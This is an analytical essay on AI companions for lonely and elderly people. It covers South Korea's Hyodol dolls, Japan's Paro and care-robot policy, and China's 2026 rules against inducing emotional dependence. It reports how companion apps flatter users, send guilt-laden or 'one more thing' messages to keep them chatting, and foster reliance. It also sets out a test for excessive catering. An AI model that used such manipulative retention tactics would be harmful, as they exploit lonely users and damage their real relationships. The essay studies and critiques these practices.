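Suppose a user values a month of his old social life at 300 yuan. He now spends his evenings on the app, has lost touch with his friends, and values a month of his current life at 250. If the app vanished, he would have neither the app nor his friends, and would value a month at 100. He would therefore want 150 yuan to give up the app for a month, which a survey would record as its benefit, even though he is 50 yuan a month worse off than if he had never started.

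For a man who never had those friends, the two comparisons might give the same answer, and the app could be worth what he pays for it. But we can't tell him apart from the man who lost his friends by payment alone.

The experiments offer some evidence that people can want AI more without benefiting more from it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a sociable model increased people's wish for AI companionship without improving their wellbeing. A company could therefore create some of the demand that economists would later count as benefit. The ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' study had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and those who did so for two weeks became less lonely. They also said they used AI less afterwards, although usage records from some participants showed no clear difference between the groups. AI's practical help, which a loneliness score doesn't measure,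 may still have made it worth the money to them.

People can also underestimate how an AI companion will make them feel. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, people expected to feel lonelier after talking to the companion than they did. People who have never tried a companion may therefore offer too little for one, though those who have come to rely on one may offer too much.

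## What have companion robots for the elderly shown in South Korea, Japan and China?

Companion robots comfort many lonely old people, and some owners become so attached that they struggle to give the robot up. There is weaker evidence that the robots reduce loneliness or depression over several months, because the larger studies had no comparison group. In South Korea, the customer is often a city government that wants to know whether an old person is safe. Robot makers therefore have less reason to prolong conversations than companion app makers do, though they still design their robots to be loved.

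### A doll that plays a grandchild

Hyodol is a soft doll, about 38 centimetres tall, that looks and talks like a young child. A South Korean company of the same name makes it for old people, especially those who live alone. The doll wakes its owner, sings, sets quizzes, and reminds her to eat. *Local municipalities use AI robots to improve care for elderly* (Bahk, 2022) describes a Hyodol that asks its owner to take her medicine after lunch and then hold its hands.

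The doll also monitors her. It has touch sensors in its head, hands, ears and body, along with microphones and motion sensors (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*). Twice a day it asks about her mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicine. A language model then classifies her answers as positive, neutral or negative (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*). Her guardian and the local welfare centre can follow the results in an app.

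The owner of a Hyodol doll can send an emergency message to a guardian or official by holding its hand for more than three seconds, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone*. The doll can also notify a carer if its owner stops responding, Hyodol's chief executive told Aju Korea Daily. A similar doll called Kumdori, which the city of Daejeon gave to 1,000 old people, may have saved a life in 2025. A woman in her 70s told it that she wanted to die, and the control centre sent police, who helped her reach a hospital, The Korea Times reported.

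About 14,500 Hyodol dolls were in use in June 2026, according to company figures in the AFP report *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (Arab News, 2026). Some belong to individuals, and others are in nursing homes or on loan from local governments. That month, 185 local governments used Hyodol and 124 used a rival doll called Chorong, according to Gu Yeji (2026) and a companion article in the Seoul newspaper *Segye Ilbo*.

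Public money pays for many of the dolls. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Dangjin Elderly Living Alone to Be Cared for by AI Robot* that 100 people in the city of Dangjin received one under a project with a budget of 180 million won, or about 1,300 dollars per person. The national government paid half, through a competition run by the agency that promotes South Korea's robot industry. The project therefore serves as both a welfare program for the city and a source of sales for the industry.

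### What the doll says

When an owner comes home, the doll may say, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day," and then ask her to take it along next time. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, told AFP she wanted the greeting to feel like the warmest welcome in the world.

The companion app in the Friday example used almost the same line to keep the man at home. Hyodol says it after the owner comes home, so it doesn't stop her from leaving, although a woman who half believes it might feel guilty about going out again. The company also made the doll act dependent on its owner, so it asks her to pat its head and share snacks that it can't eat. Kim said this was because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them.

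One of the owners AFP interviewed, 78-year-old Bang Chun-ja, said she prefers the doll to people because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt". On the scale Sharma and colleagues use, this preference would suggest at least moderate attachment. It is harder to tell whether her reliance on the doll is harmful. Before it arrived, she had been severely depressed after back surgery and spent hours staring at the ceiling. Her daughter lives far away and has health problems of her own. Nothing in AFP's report suggests that the doll took her away from anyone, but someone used to company that never hurts them might make less effort to find friends.

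*AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) studies the emotional language between the doll and its owners. Its examples include greetings such as "I missed you", reminders that express concern about a missed meal, and comforting replies such as "It's okay to feel tired sometimes". Under Li and colleagues' rule, none of these is sycophantic in itself.

Jung and Kim conclude that emotional communication plays a critical role in reducing depression, based on interviews with seven people who lived alone and had used the doll for at least five months. They chose people without pets or family nearby, who had more reason than most to become attached. The interviews are good evidence of how such owners talk about the doll, but they can't show that its language made anyone less depressed.

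Hyodol also says things its owners don't want to hear. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his 60s whom the Korea Herald interviewed for *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026), said its constant reminders to drink water, take his medicine and go outside annoyed him at first. He later began getting up earlier, walking and exercising. His welfare centre had chosen the doll, and it wanted him to take his medicine. A companion app that selected its replies by what users liked in the first week might well have dropped the reminders.

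### How well the dolls work

Jung, Kim and colleagues followed 278 Hyodol users in areas of South Korea with few doctors. Their average age was 81, and 93 per cent lived alone.

| Measure | At the start | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score (0 to 15) | 6.69 | 5.05 |
| People at high risk of depression | 92 | 51 |
| Loneliness score (20 to 80) | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed (0 to 20) | 11.2 | 12.2 |

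These improvements are modest, and everyone in the study had a doll, so we can't know how people would have done without one. Participants joined in winter and answered the second survey in summer or autumn, when they might have felt better anyway. They also received home care and video interviews about their mood. The 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depression showed no clear improvement.

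The company's own study is larger but has a similar weakness, because it also compared the same people before and after they used the doll. Among about 1,230 people, the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7 per cent, according to the Korea Herald.

A smaller, six-week trial did have a control group. It enrolled 69 older adults with cognitive decline and measured their general health, depression and cognitive function. Depression fell among those with very mild impairment, compared with similar people in the control group. Those with mild impairment did better on the cognitive test, while those with moderate impairment didn't clearly improve on any measure.

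That makes two clear results out of nine (three outcomes in each of three groups). If the doll had no effect and the nine results were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of at least one such result and about a 7 per cent chance of two or more. The trial is therefore mildly encouraging, but it needs repeating before a city relies on it.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study with more favourable results. It followed 60 people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. The review also covers a Hyodol study in which loneliness and depression decreased, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

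It can also be hard to separate a robot's effects from those of the attention that comes with it. *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) tested a robot called PIO on 66 people with dementia at day care centres in South Korea. Half had twelve 50-minute sessions with the robot, and the rest had their usual care. The robot group's average cognitive score rose from 18.1 to 21.9, while the other group's stayed at 18.2. The extra ten hours of organised activity might have produced much of that gain without a robot.

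### Does talking more help?

The two longest studies of Hyodol had conflicting results on whether people who talk to it more benefit more. In Jung, Kim and colleagues' study, the 21 people who most often started a free conversation improved by 4.7 points on the depression scale, compared with 1.0 points for the 22 who did so least. But nobody assigned participants to talk more or less, and those who talked most may have started out more depressed and had more room to improve.

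In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) gave people a ChatGPT-based version of Hyodol and recorded their conversations with it for eight months in 2024. They analysed 12 frequent users: four older adults, four middle-aged men with little money, and four people with disabilities. The middle-aged men talked the most, and as a group they became lonelier. Some of the older and disabled users, who talked a moderate amount, became slightly less lonely.

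Four men are too few to support a general rule. One of them, aged 57, accounted for 4,943 of the 13,403 recorded exchanges (37 per cent), averaging about 20 a day. Lee and colleagues suggest that a closer bond with the doll may have made the men more aware of what they lacked. The men may equally have talked more because their lives were getting worse. In their conversations they often criticised themselves, sounded pessimistic about politics and complained about the doll's technical faults.

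The study still illustrates why a company or a city shouldn't treat conversation as proof of benefit, since the group that talked with the doll most was the one that became lonelier.

### Paro and other robots in Japan

Paro, Japan's best-known companion robot, looks like a furry baby seal. It moves its head and flippers, makes seal noises, and responds to touch and voices, but it doesn't speak. Care homes mostly use it to calm people with dementia.

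*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested whether Paro helps when no health professional leads the session. The researchers assigned six care facilities, with 85 participants in total, to use Paro either once or three times a week for a month. The burden on carers fell in the facilities that used it three times a week. Symptoms such as agitation also seemed to ease, but the margin of error included no change. Because the trial only compared how often Paro was used, it doesn't show whether Paro works better than an ordinary soft toy.

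*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of dementia research, describes a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more.

Some talking robots in Japan depend on people communicating through them. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial with 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The robot, BOCCO emo, helped them talk to human operators or their own families. If such a robot relieves loneliness, that is partly because of the people it connects users with.

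In a much smaller but far longer study, *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 kept Sharp's talking robot RoBoHoN at home for a year and a half. All had mild cognitive impairment or a psychotic illness that began late in life. Their scores on psychological tests didn't consistently improve, but they enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of the five wanted to keep it.

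The women may have enjoyed the robot in ways the tests don't measure. Still, a company that measured success only by whether they wanted to continue would report a rate of 80 per cent, even though the test scores would give a doctor little reason to prescribe the robot. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, Jin's review of many such trials, finds that the benefits faded over time in several of them. Robots worked best when carers took part and followed a clear plan.

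### What happened to Japan's growth target

In 2007 the Japanese government launched Innovation 25, a programme to raise productivity and growth through technology, including robotics. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *China's Industrial Policy Drives Boom in Eldercare Robots*, the state invested heavily in healthcare robots, and supporters hoped they would spare Japan from relying on migrant care workers. However, Japan now recruits carers from Southeast Asia and has been making it easier for them to work in people's homes.

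In 2013, the government set a more specific target of expanding the market for care robots to 50 billion yen by 2020. At the end of the decade, sales were still a small fraction of that.

The anthropologist James Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* helps explain the shortfall. Wright watched one nursing home try out a lifting machine, Paro and a humanoid robot called Pepper. The robots gave staff more to supervise instead of freeing them to spend time with residents. Staff found the lifting machine slow and cumbersome. Pepper was supposed to lead exercises, but a staff member had to stand beside it and encourage residents to join in. One resident became so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

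Care workers in Seoul also said that maintaining Hyodol dolls had added to their workload, though they thought it worth the effort, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*.

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found a more favourable result for staffing in Japanese nursing homes. They used differences in local subsidies to estimate the effect of adopting robots. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The study also covers lifting and monitoring equipment, so it provides little evidence about companionship, but it suggests that a robot can be useful in a care home without replacing staff.

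Japan's experience is the best available test of a growth target in this field, and Japan missed its market target because demand was too low. Officials paid for research and equipment, but many care homes didn't buy the robots or found them more trouble than they were worth. Nothing suggests that the target led manufacturers to make robots that old people couldn't give up, though one resident became very attached to Paro.

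The same could happen in China, where subsidies also go mainly to purchases and some buyers of AI toys already complain that the toys are dull. But Japan set its target before language models could hold a long conversation. If a government sets a similar target now, old people may want to use the product every day.

Japanese developers are also working on robots for chores rather than companionship. In October 2026, South Korea's *Financial News* described one that shakes out T-shirts and lays them flat. Its developers want it to take over tasks that don't require care staff.

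### China's trials and the argument about motives

China's national trials of elder-care robots began in 2025 and run until 2027. A project for private homes has to place robots in at least 200 households and test them for at least six months. Each project would therefore be larger than most of the studies described here, and long enough for the novelty to wear off. To find out whether the robots help, the companies would also need to follow similar households without robots.

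The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese government is promoting these robots to boost manufacturing and growth rather than because it has carefully assessed what old people need. It notes that the 2021 five-year plan has long sections on innovation and industry but only a tiny one on elder care. In 2023 the industry ministry and other departments told officials to support humanoid robots as the next major industry. A year later, humanoid robots appeared in a national policy on elder care.

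The most persuasive evidence for the argument is the order of those two documents, which suggests that officials had a product in mind before they had a use for it. The length of each section in a five-year plan is weaker evidence, since officials can cover care briefly there and leave the details to other policies. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which oversees elder care, also helps run the robot trials. A product that began as industrial policy can still be useful to the people who receive it.

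Comparing what the policy promotes with what old people ask for is a better way to judge it. China's AI Plus Consumption Opinions list emotional companionship first among what companion and care robots should do better. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a South Korean survey of 104 people aged 65 and over, who most wanted help with emergencies and safety. About a third wanted a robot that checks on them in the bathroom, and nearly 30 per cent worried that having a robot would mean fewer visitors.

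The survey was small, and it asked about robots that move and act in the home, so people may not have been thinking of companionship. Chinese respondents might also answer differently. But the worry about visits is a good reason to ask old people what they want before buying robots for them.

Some Chinese users talk to ordinary smart speakers instead of companion robots. Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to hers every day and likes that it never loses patience when she repeats herself. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, says older people are more prone to becoming attached to AI because it is patient, compliant and always available.

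### When the city is the customer

A companion app earns money from its users. When a city buys a doll, the company is paid for delivering it, and long conversations may only add to the company's computing costs. The company's incentives depend on what the city considers when deciding whether to buy more.

Published evaluations give some idea of what cities value, and none of the examples below treats minutes of conversation as a result in itself. Busan Metropolitan City runs a monitoring service, without a companion doll, for people who live alone. The city reports that someone reaches a person in an emergency in 15.25 minutes on average, that unnecessary ambulance call-outs fell by 80 per cent, and that 97.7 per cent of users want to continue. The Hyodol studies measured depression, loneliness, medicine and satisfaction. The announcement of the Dangjin project gives the number of recipients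 and the budget.

| What the city counts | Does longer conversation help the company? | Does reliance help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots delivered | No | No |
| Emergencies detected | A little, if people mention problems | A little, if reliant users answer more check-ins |
| Loneliness and depression scores | Only if talking makes people feel better | No, if the survey picks up the harm |
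| Contact with family and friends | No, if it replaces that contact | No |
| Users who want to continue | Possibly | Yes |

Safety gives the company a reason to want regular contact but not long contact. Two one-minute check-ins a day can reveal that a woman has stopped eating, and three hours of chat would add little. A city that paid for alerts could still get a bad result, because the company could simply issue more of them. In one test, Jung, Lee and colleagues used Hyodol data to look for depression among 45 people. The system caught nine of the ten who had it, but it also flagged 28 of the 35 who didn't. Picking 37 people at random would have caught about eight of the ten. Busan's count of unnecessary call-outs would help discourage false alarms like these.

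The last row of the table shows the weak point of public purchasing. If a city asks users whether they want to keep the robot, both people who enjoy it and people who can't manage without it will say yes. If the contract depends on that answer, the company again has a reason to encourage attachment.

A company that sells to cities can still learn from conversations. Hyodol uses voice recordings internally to train its chatbot, according to Kim Ji-hee, but she didn't say which replies the company rewards in training.

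The customer may also change. A South Korean health ministry official said in October 2026 that the government would support care technology through welfare equipment and vouchers, The Korea Daily reported. If old people or their families can spend a voucher on any robot they like, companies will have to appeal to them directly. That would give users more choice, which many would welcome, but robots that nag might sell less well.

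Even with vouchers, the market would be small. The Korea Times cites a forecast that South Korea's care robot market will reach 235.6 billion won in 2027, which is about 0.01 per cent of the country's GDP.

### Consent and surveillance

Users of Hyodol agree in advance to share information about their sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers. In Jung, Lee and colleagues' study, participants also consented to the use of their location, daily routines and voice recordings for research.

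Dementia makes this kind of consent less reliable. In the six-week trial of people with cognitive decline, the researchers read the consent form aloud to each participant and collected a signature. A person may understand the form when she signs it but forget by the next week that the doll records her. Someone with more severe dementia may not understand that the doll is a machine. Jung and Kim warn that such a user may mistake its simulated empathy for real affection.

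The doll's childlike character makes the problem worse. A woman who would tell a social worker that she is fine might admit to her "grandchild" that she hasn't eaten for two days. She benefits if a welfare worker sees this and brings her a meal, but she confided in what felt like a member of her family, and the information went to an official. The woman in Daejeon may be alive because a doll passed on what she said, so a ban on sharing would be a mistake. It would be reasonable to remind users regularly who can hear them, and to share a warning without the whole conversation.

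Monitoring can also change how families behave. A nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang told AFP that she had seen it ease depression, but she worried that relatives might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents. This could happen even if the doll never flattered anyone and its owner never grew attached to it. The doll's records wouldn't show this harm, so someone would also have to ask how often the family visited.

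### When someone takes the robot away

Sharma and colleagues judge reliance by what happens when the AI is unavailable, and breakdowns and trial periods provide some informal evidence. Kim Choong-ki's doll was once away for a month for repairs. "I felt so empty", he told the Korea Herald, adding that he just waited for it to come back. Another user, Jin Deok-soon, received Hyodol for a three-month trial and couldn't bear to return it. She said she has no real friends and feels bored and lonely without it.

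Neither account proves that the doll did harm. Kim was healthier and more active with it than before, and grieving for a pet doesn't mean that someone shouldn't have had one. But both accounts suggest that a trial isn't a neutral way to find out whether someone wants a companion, because after three months, refusing it can mean giving up something that feels like a friend. China's AI Plus Consumption Opinions encourage companies to offer AI products on trial in care homes, where this problem could easily arise.

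Public funding adds another risk, because it can end for reasons unrelated to the user. Dangjin's project won support in two consecutive annual competitions, but it could lose the next one. A doll that talks through ChatGPT also needs someone to keep paying for the service. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in research studies. Lee and colleagues collected the dolls after eight months. By then, some of the older adults were calling theirs "our Hyodol" and had told the doll that they felt lonely without it.

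### How much applies to language-model companions

The older robots show that people can become attached to a machine that can't agree with them. Paro can't speak, yet one resident wouldn't eat without it. Removing flattery from a companion app would make its advice more honest, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent emotional reliance. A familiar presence, a daily routine and the feeling of being needed may be enough to create it.

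The findings on the robots' benefits are harder to apply to companion apps. Many of the studies were of people around 80 with few visitors, often with a carer or welfare worker taking part. A healthy 25-year-old using an app alone has more people to lose touch with and nobody checking on him.

We also can't learn much from the older devices about flattery that adapts to the user. Early versions of Hyodol followed fixed rules, and users often complained that it couldn't hold a natural conversation. A scripted doll may tell every owner that it loves her, but it can't learn from conversation which beliefs she wants confirmed.

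Suppose a woman with early dementia can't find her purse and tells the doll that her son has stolen it. A scripted doll might say it is sorry she is upset and suggest a song. A language model could help her look for the purse, or it could agree that her son has been behaving suspiciously and ask what else is missing. She is upset and may hold a false belief, the combination that produced the most errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

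Hyodol now uses ChatGPT for free conversation, so whether the doll flatters its owners is no longer a hypothetical question. The recent studies recorded how often people talked to it, what they said and how they felt. To answer that question, researchers would also have to check the doll's replies, especially when owners are wrong about their medicine, money or family.

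## Can a state promote AI companionship and forbid dependence on it?

A state can legally do both, as China does in a single regulation, the Interim Measures. The government encourages companies to offer AI companionship to old people and forbids them to induce emotional dependence in anyone. The ban is hard to apply because officials haven't defined how much flattery is too much. Reported enforcement so far has mostly concerned sexual content and weak age checks.

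The Cyberspace Administration drafted the Interim Measures and issued them on 10 April 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated all 32 articles, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English.

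### Which services the rules cover

The rules apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Such interaction includes care, companionship and support by text, voice, images or video. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

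Xingye meets this definition, but Talkie probably doesn't, because MiniMax offers it to people outside China. A doll that talks like a grandchild would count, but a robot seal that only squeaks probably wouldn't, since it doesn't imitate a person.

General assistants are the difficult case because someone may open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and end up telling it about his divorce every night. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026) that the key word is "continuing". In her view, a work tool breaks the rules if its maker quietly adds emotional memory and it gradually becomes a companion. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, was less sure that companies could find the boundary. He told *National Business Daily* (2026) that people understand "emotion" differently, so it is unclear when a conversation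 becomes emotional interaction.

### What companies may not do

Under Article 8, the rule on flattery, companies may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. The rule is much narrower if a company must do all of these things to break it than if one is enough.

In City-Yuwa's translation of the article, the catering must both induce dependence and harm relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes a looser rule, under which either would be enough. The Chinese wording, printed in *Economic Information Daily* (2026), puts the damage to relationships last, where it reads like a result that the other conduct must have. If so, a company could flatter a man who has no friends as much as it liked, because he has no relationships to damage.

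The same article also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. This might cover the character that says on Friday it has been looking forward all day to talking. But an official would have to show that the man's decision to stay home was unreasonable, and he may have had a good reason, such as illness.

Article 10 prohibits companies from offering services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. The ban covers goals, but a company can cause dependence without intending to. If a team picks the version of its model that brings back the most users, its only goal is retention, even if that version works by making people reliant.

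The rule on leaving is much more concrete. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not delay the user by continuing the conversation. That seems to forbid the "one more thing" message that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. An inspector could check compliance by saying goodbye 200 times, as those researchers did, though companies may argue about whether "I should go to bed" counts as asking to leave.

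Other duties depend on the user's age. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a mode for minors with time limits and let parents block characters and restrict spending. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people.

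For old people, companies must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently, and respond to questions and requests for help. These duties are much vaguer, and they don't limit which characters an old person can talk to.

A company must file a safety assessment with the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a service, adds related features, or makes major changes using new technology, and also when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers eight areas, including training data, responses to crises, and users' ages and time spent. Just Security points out that emotional dependence isn't one of them. Still, the assessment includes time spent, and although investors like to see that figure rise, a regulator could treat a sudden rise as a reason to look more closely.

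### How the draft changed

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates it in full. The final version is stricter than the draft in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for work, education and similar tools |
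| Flattery | No specific ban | Ban on excessive catering |
| Imitating an old user's relatives | Forbidden | No ban |
| Dependence | Company must assess users' dependence and intervene in addiction | Company must show a warning when it finds signs of dependence |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives |
| After two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
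| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent required | Separate consent required only for sensitive personal information |
| Encouraged uses | Culture and companionship for old people, once companies have fully shown safety | Culture, childcare, companionship for old people and support for particular groups |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft encouraged companionship for old people but banned companies from imitating their relatives, as Sixth Tone reported at the time. The final text still encourages companionship but drops the ban. Under the draft, a doll like South Korea's Hyodol, which plays a grandchild, might have been illegal in China. Companies can now sell such a doll or offer a widow a simulation of her late husband.

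There are reasonable arguments for and against that change. Some people find comfort in a simulated relative, and a ban would have denied an adult that choice just because of her age. But a woman with dementia might believe her son is really talking to her, which would make it very easy to sell her things. The ban on manipulation still protects her in principle, but only after someone notices the manipulation.

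The final text narrows the duty to assess dependence. The draft required companies to judge how dependent users were and to intervene in cases of addiction. Under the final text, companies must still be able to warn users about excessive dependence, which implies some means of detecting it. If they find signs of dependence, they must remind the user, with a pop-up or something similar, that an AI is producing the replies. A company that checks less carefully will find fewer signs and show fewer warnings.

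The weaker duty does protect privacy. To assess everyone's dependence, a company would have to analyse users' most intimate conversations, and it could use the results to find the customers least likely to leave. The Carnegie Endowment and others had also worried about the draft's scope. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it critical whether the rules covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. Monitoring the feelings of everyone who uses a chatbot would have been an enormous task.

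The change to the rule on training data may matter more for model character than any of the warnings. Chai trained its reward model on excerpts from users' conversations, labelled by whether the user kept talking. The draft would have required a Chinese company to get each user's separate consent to do that, and Geopolitechs thought this would make such data almost impossible to obtain. The final text requires separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information. Talk about illness or sex would probably count, but much everyday chat probably wouldn't, so companies have more freedom to train on what keeps people talking.

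### How an official could test for excessive catering

The agencies don't define excessive catering, and Zhang Linghan says there is no numerical standard for inducing addiction either. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reviewed the draft and expected national standards to fill in such details. When the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute also called for supporting standards. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University wants the principles turned into "executable and auditable technical code".

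A tester could give a model the same situation twice, changing only what the user wants to hear. In one version of the Friday message, the man leans towards staying home, and in the other he is just as tired but leans towards going. The tester would send several hundred such pairs, count how often the model recommends staying home, and then ask experienced human advisers to answer the same messages.

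Suppose the advisers recommend staying home in 55 per cent of cases when the user leans towards it and 40 per cent when he leans against it. Their advice shifts by 15 points, which is reasonable, because a person's wishes are some evidence of what is good for him. If the model's figures are 80 and 35 per cent, its advice shifts by 45 points. The extra 30 points are a fair measure of how far the model caters excessively to the user, and a standard could limit them.

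The tester should also compare the model's overall recommendations with the advisers', because a model that tells everyone to go out would have a gap of zero and still give bad advice to people who are ill. The companion should have its usual system prompt and a history of earlier conversations, since both can change how much it flatters. The test should include simulated users who seem lonely or dependent, and the tester should report their results separately. A model that flatters only 2 per cent of users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, would add just 2 points to the average even if it flattered those users every time.

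Xue notes that regulators can't easily supervise private one-to-one conversations. Such a test would also avoid this difficulty, because nobody would have to read a real user's messages. The agencies already plan a "sandbox" where companies can try out new services safely, which would be a sensible place to run the test.

But the test would only measure flattery. To show that the flattery caused dependence, the company would have to follow real users, ideally after randomly giving some of them a less agreeable version. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told *Legal Daily* (2026) that companies should, while developing a robot, separately evaluate and limit designs that may induce dependence or heavy spending. That would catch some problems early, although dependence can take months to appear.

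### What a two-hour reminder can do

If the man starts talking to the app at six on Friday and stays on it, his first reminder arrives at eight, when his friend has probably already started dinner.

The reminder comes too late to affect the advice that kept him home. Cheng and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation, which takes minutes, could make people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. Most users may never see the reminder. The research firm CIC put average use of MiniMax's companion apps at just over 70 minutes a day, and even someone who talks for four hours a day could avoid the reminder by using the app in several sittings. The agencies don't specify how long a break must be to restart the count.

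The reminder could still help users who lose track of time and would rather have gone to bed. Its final wording tells them to watch the time rather than to pause, which leaves more to their judgment. Users who know how long they have been talking and don't want to stop will probably just dismiss it.

### Fines and stronger sanctions

A company that breaks the rules first receives a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem, unless another law sets a penalty. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can order it to stop the service and can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), applies only if the company has endangered someone's life or health and harm has resulted, so it probably wouldn't apply if a user had only lost all their friends.

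These fines are small even for a modest app. Xingye earned at most $7.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $28,000 a day. At that rate, the largest fine would cost MiniMax a little over one day's revenue from the app.

The fine looks even smaller next to the industry estimate Just Security quotes for China's companion market in 2025, 50 billion yuan, though that estimate must cover far more than companion apps. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) reports that AI social apps had 70.3 million active users in China that November, so 50 billion yuan would come to about 700 yuan (roughly $100) per user for the year. Talkie and Xingye together earned roughly a dollar a year per monthly user.

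Suspension is a much more serious threat than a fine. Officials can stop an app from registering new accounts or order it to close. App stores must check that a companion app has filed its safety assessment, and they can refuse to list it, suspend it or remove it. A month without revenue could cost Xingye up to about $840,000, or 28 times the largest fine. A company also can't treat closure as a routine expense, as it could a fine.

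Such a severe sanction is awkward to use against flattery. An official can easily justify removing an app that offers sexual roleplay to a 13-year-old, but would find it harder to justify closing a popular app because its characters agree with adults too often, particularly without an accepted test for flattery.

### What happened from May 2026

Local officials and companies began acting before the rules took effect. *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested several companion apps in April and May and found modes for minors that users could skip with one tap, sexual suggestions, and intimate storylines that users paid to unlock. In late May, officials in Hangzhou said they had made the company behind one of the apps, EchoMe, withdraw it from sale while fixing the problems. It hadn't returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on 21 May. A technology analyst told the newspaper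 that Shanghai's cyberspace office had removed 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules.

The most visible change was the removal of custom characters from the large general assistants, which themselves stayed open. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would remove theirs on 15 July. Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice and said they would not be able to view or recover their data in the app after 15 October.

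The agencies had not ordered every company to remove its characters. Xue attributed the closures mainly to the cost of complying and uncertainty about the risks. Zhang Linghan pointed out that companies and users had made too many characters for anyone to check one by one, so closing the whole feature was safer. Closing it probably also cost Doubao little money, since companionship was never its main business and the paid features it had started to introduce in late June focused on office work.

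Some users took the closures hard. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Others tried to recreate their companions by uploading old conversations to different apps. The rules require companies to announce a closure in advance where possible, but not to help people who depend on the service. A regulation against dependence therefore caused a sudden loss for some of the people who may have been most dependent.

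Closing the features didn't end the demand for them, either. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its app for AI characters and stories. This moved companionship from an assistant that also earns money in other ways to an app that sells little else. Regulators can supervise a specialised app more easily, but its owner has a stronger reason to keep people attached to its characters.

Enforcement has been uneven. On 20 July the Cyberspace Administration announced a national campaign whose targets included AI characters with suggestive or vulgar content. After the rules took effect, *Southern Metropolis Daily* still found sexualised characters on an app called Miaowu Xiaoshouji, one of them a 16-year-old girl. In August, *Beijing News* (2026) interviewed a girl in her last year of middle school who had used one companion app for almost three years. She had one minor account and three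 adult accounts, which offered her mostly romantic storylines and set no time limit.

Flattery was not the deciding issue in any of these cases. Liu and Chen report that several companion apps were still operating in China in November, but it is unclear whether the apps' characters have become more candid.

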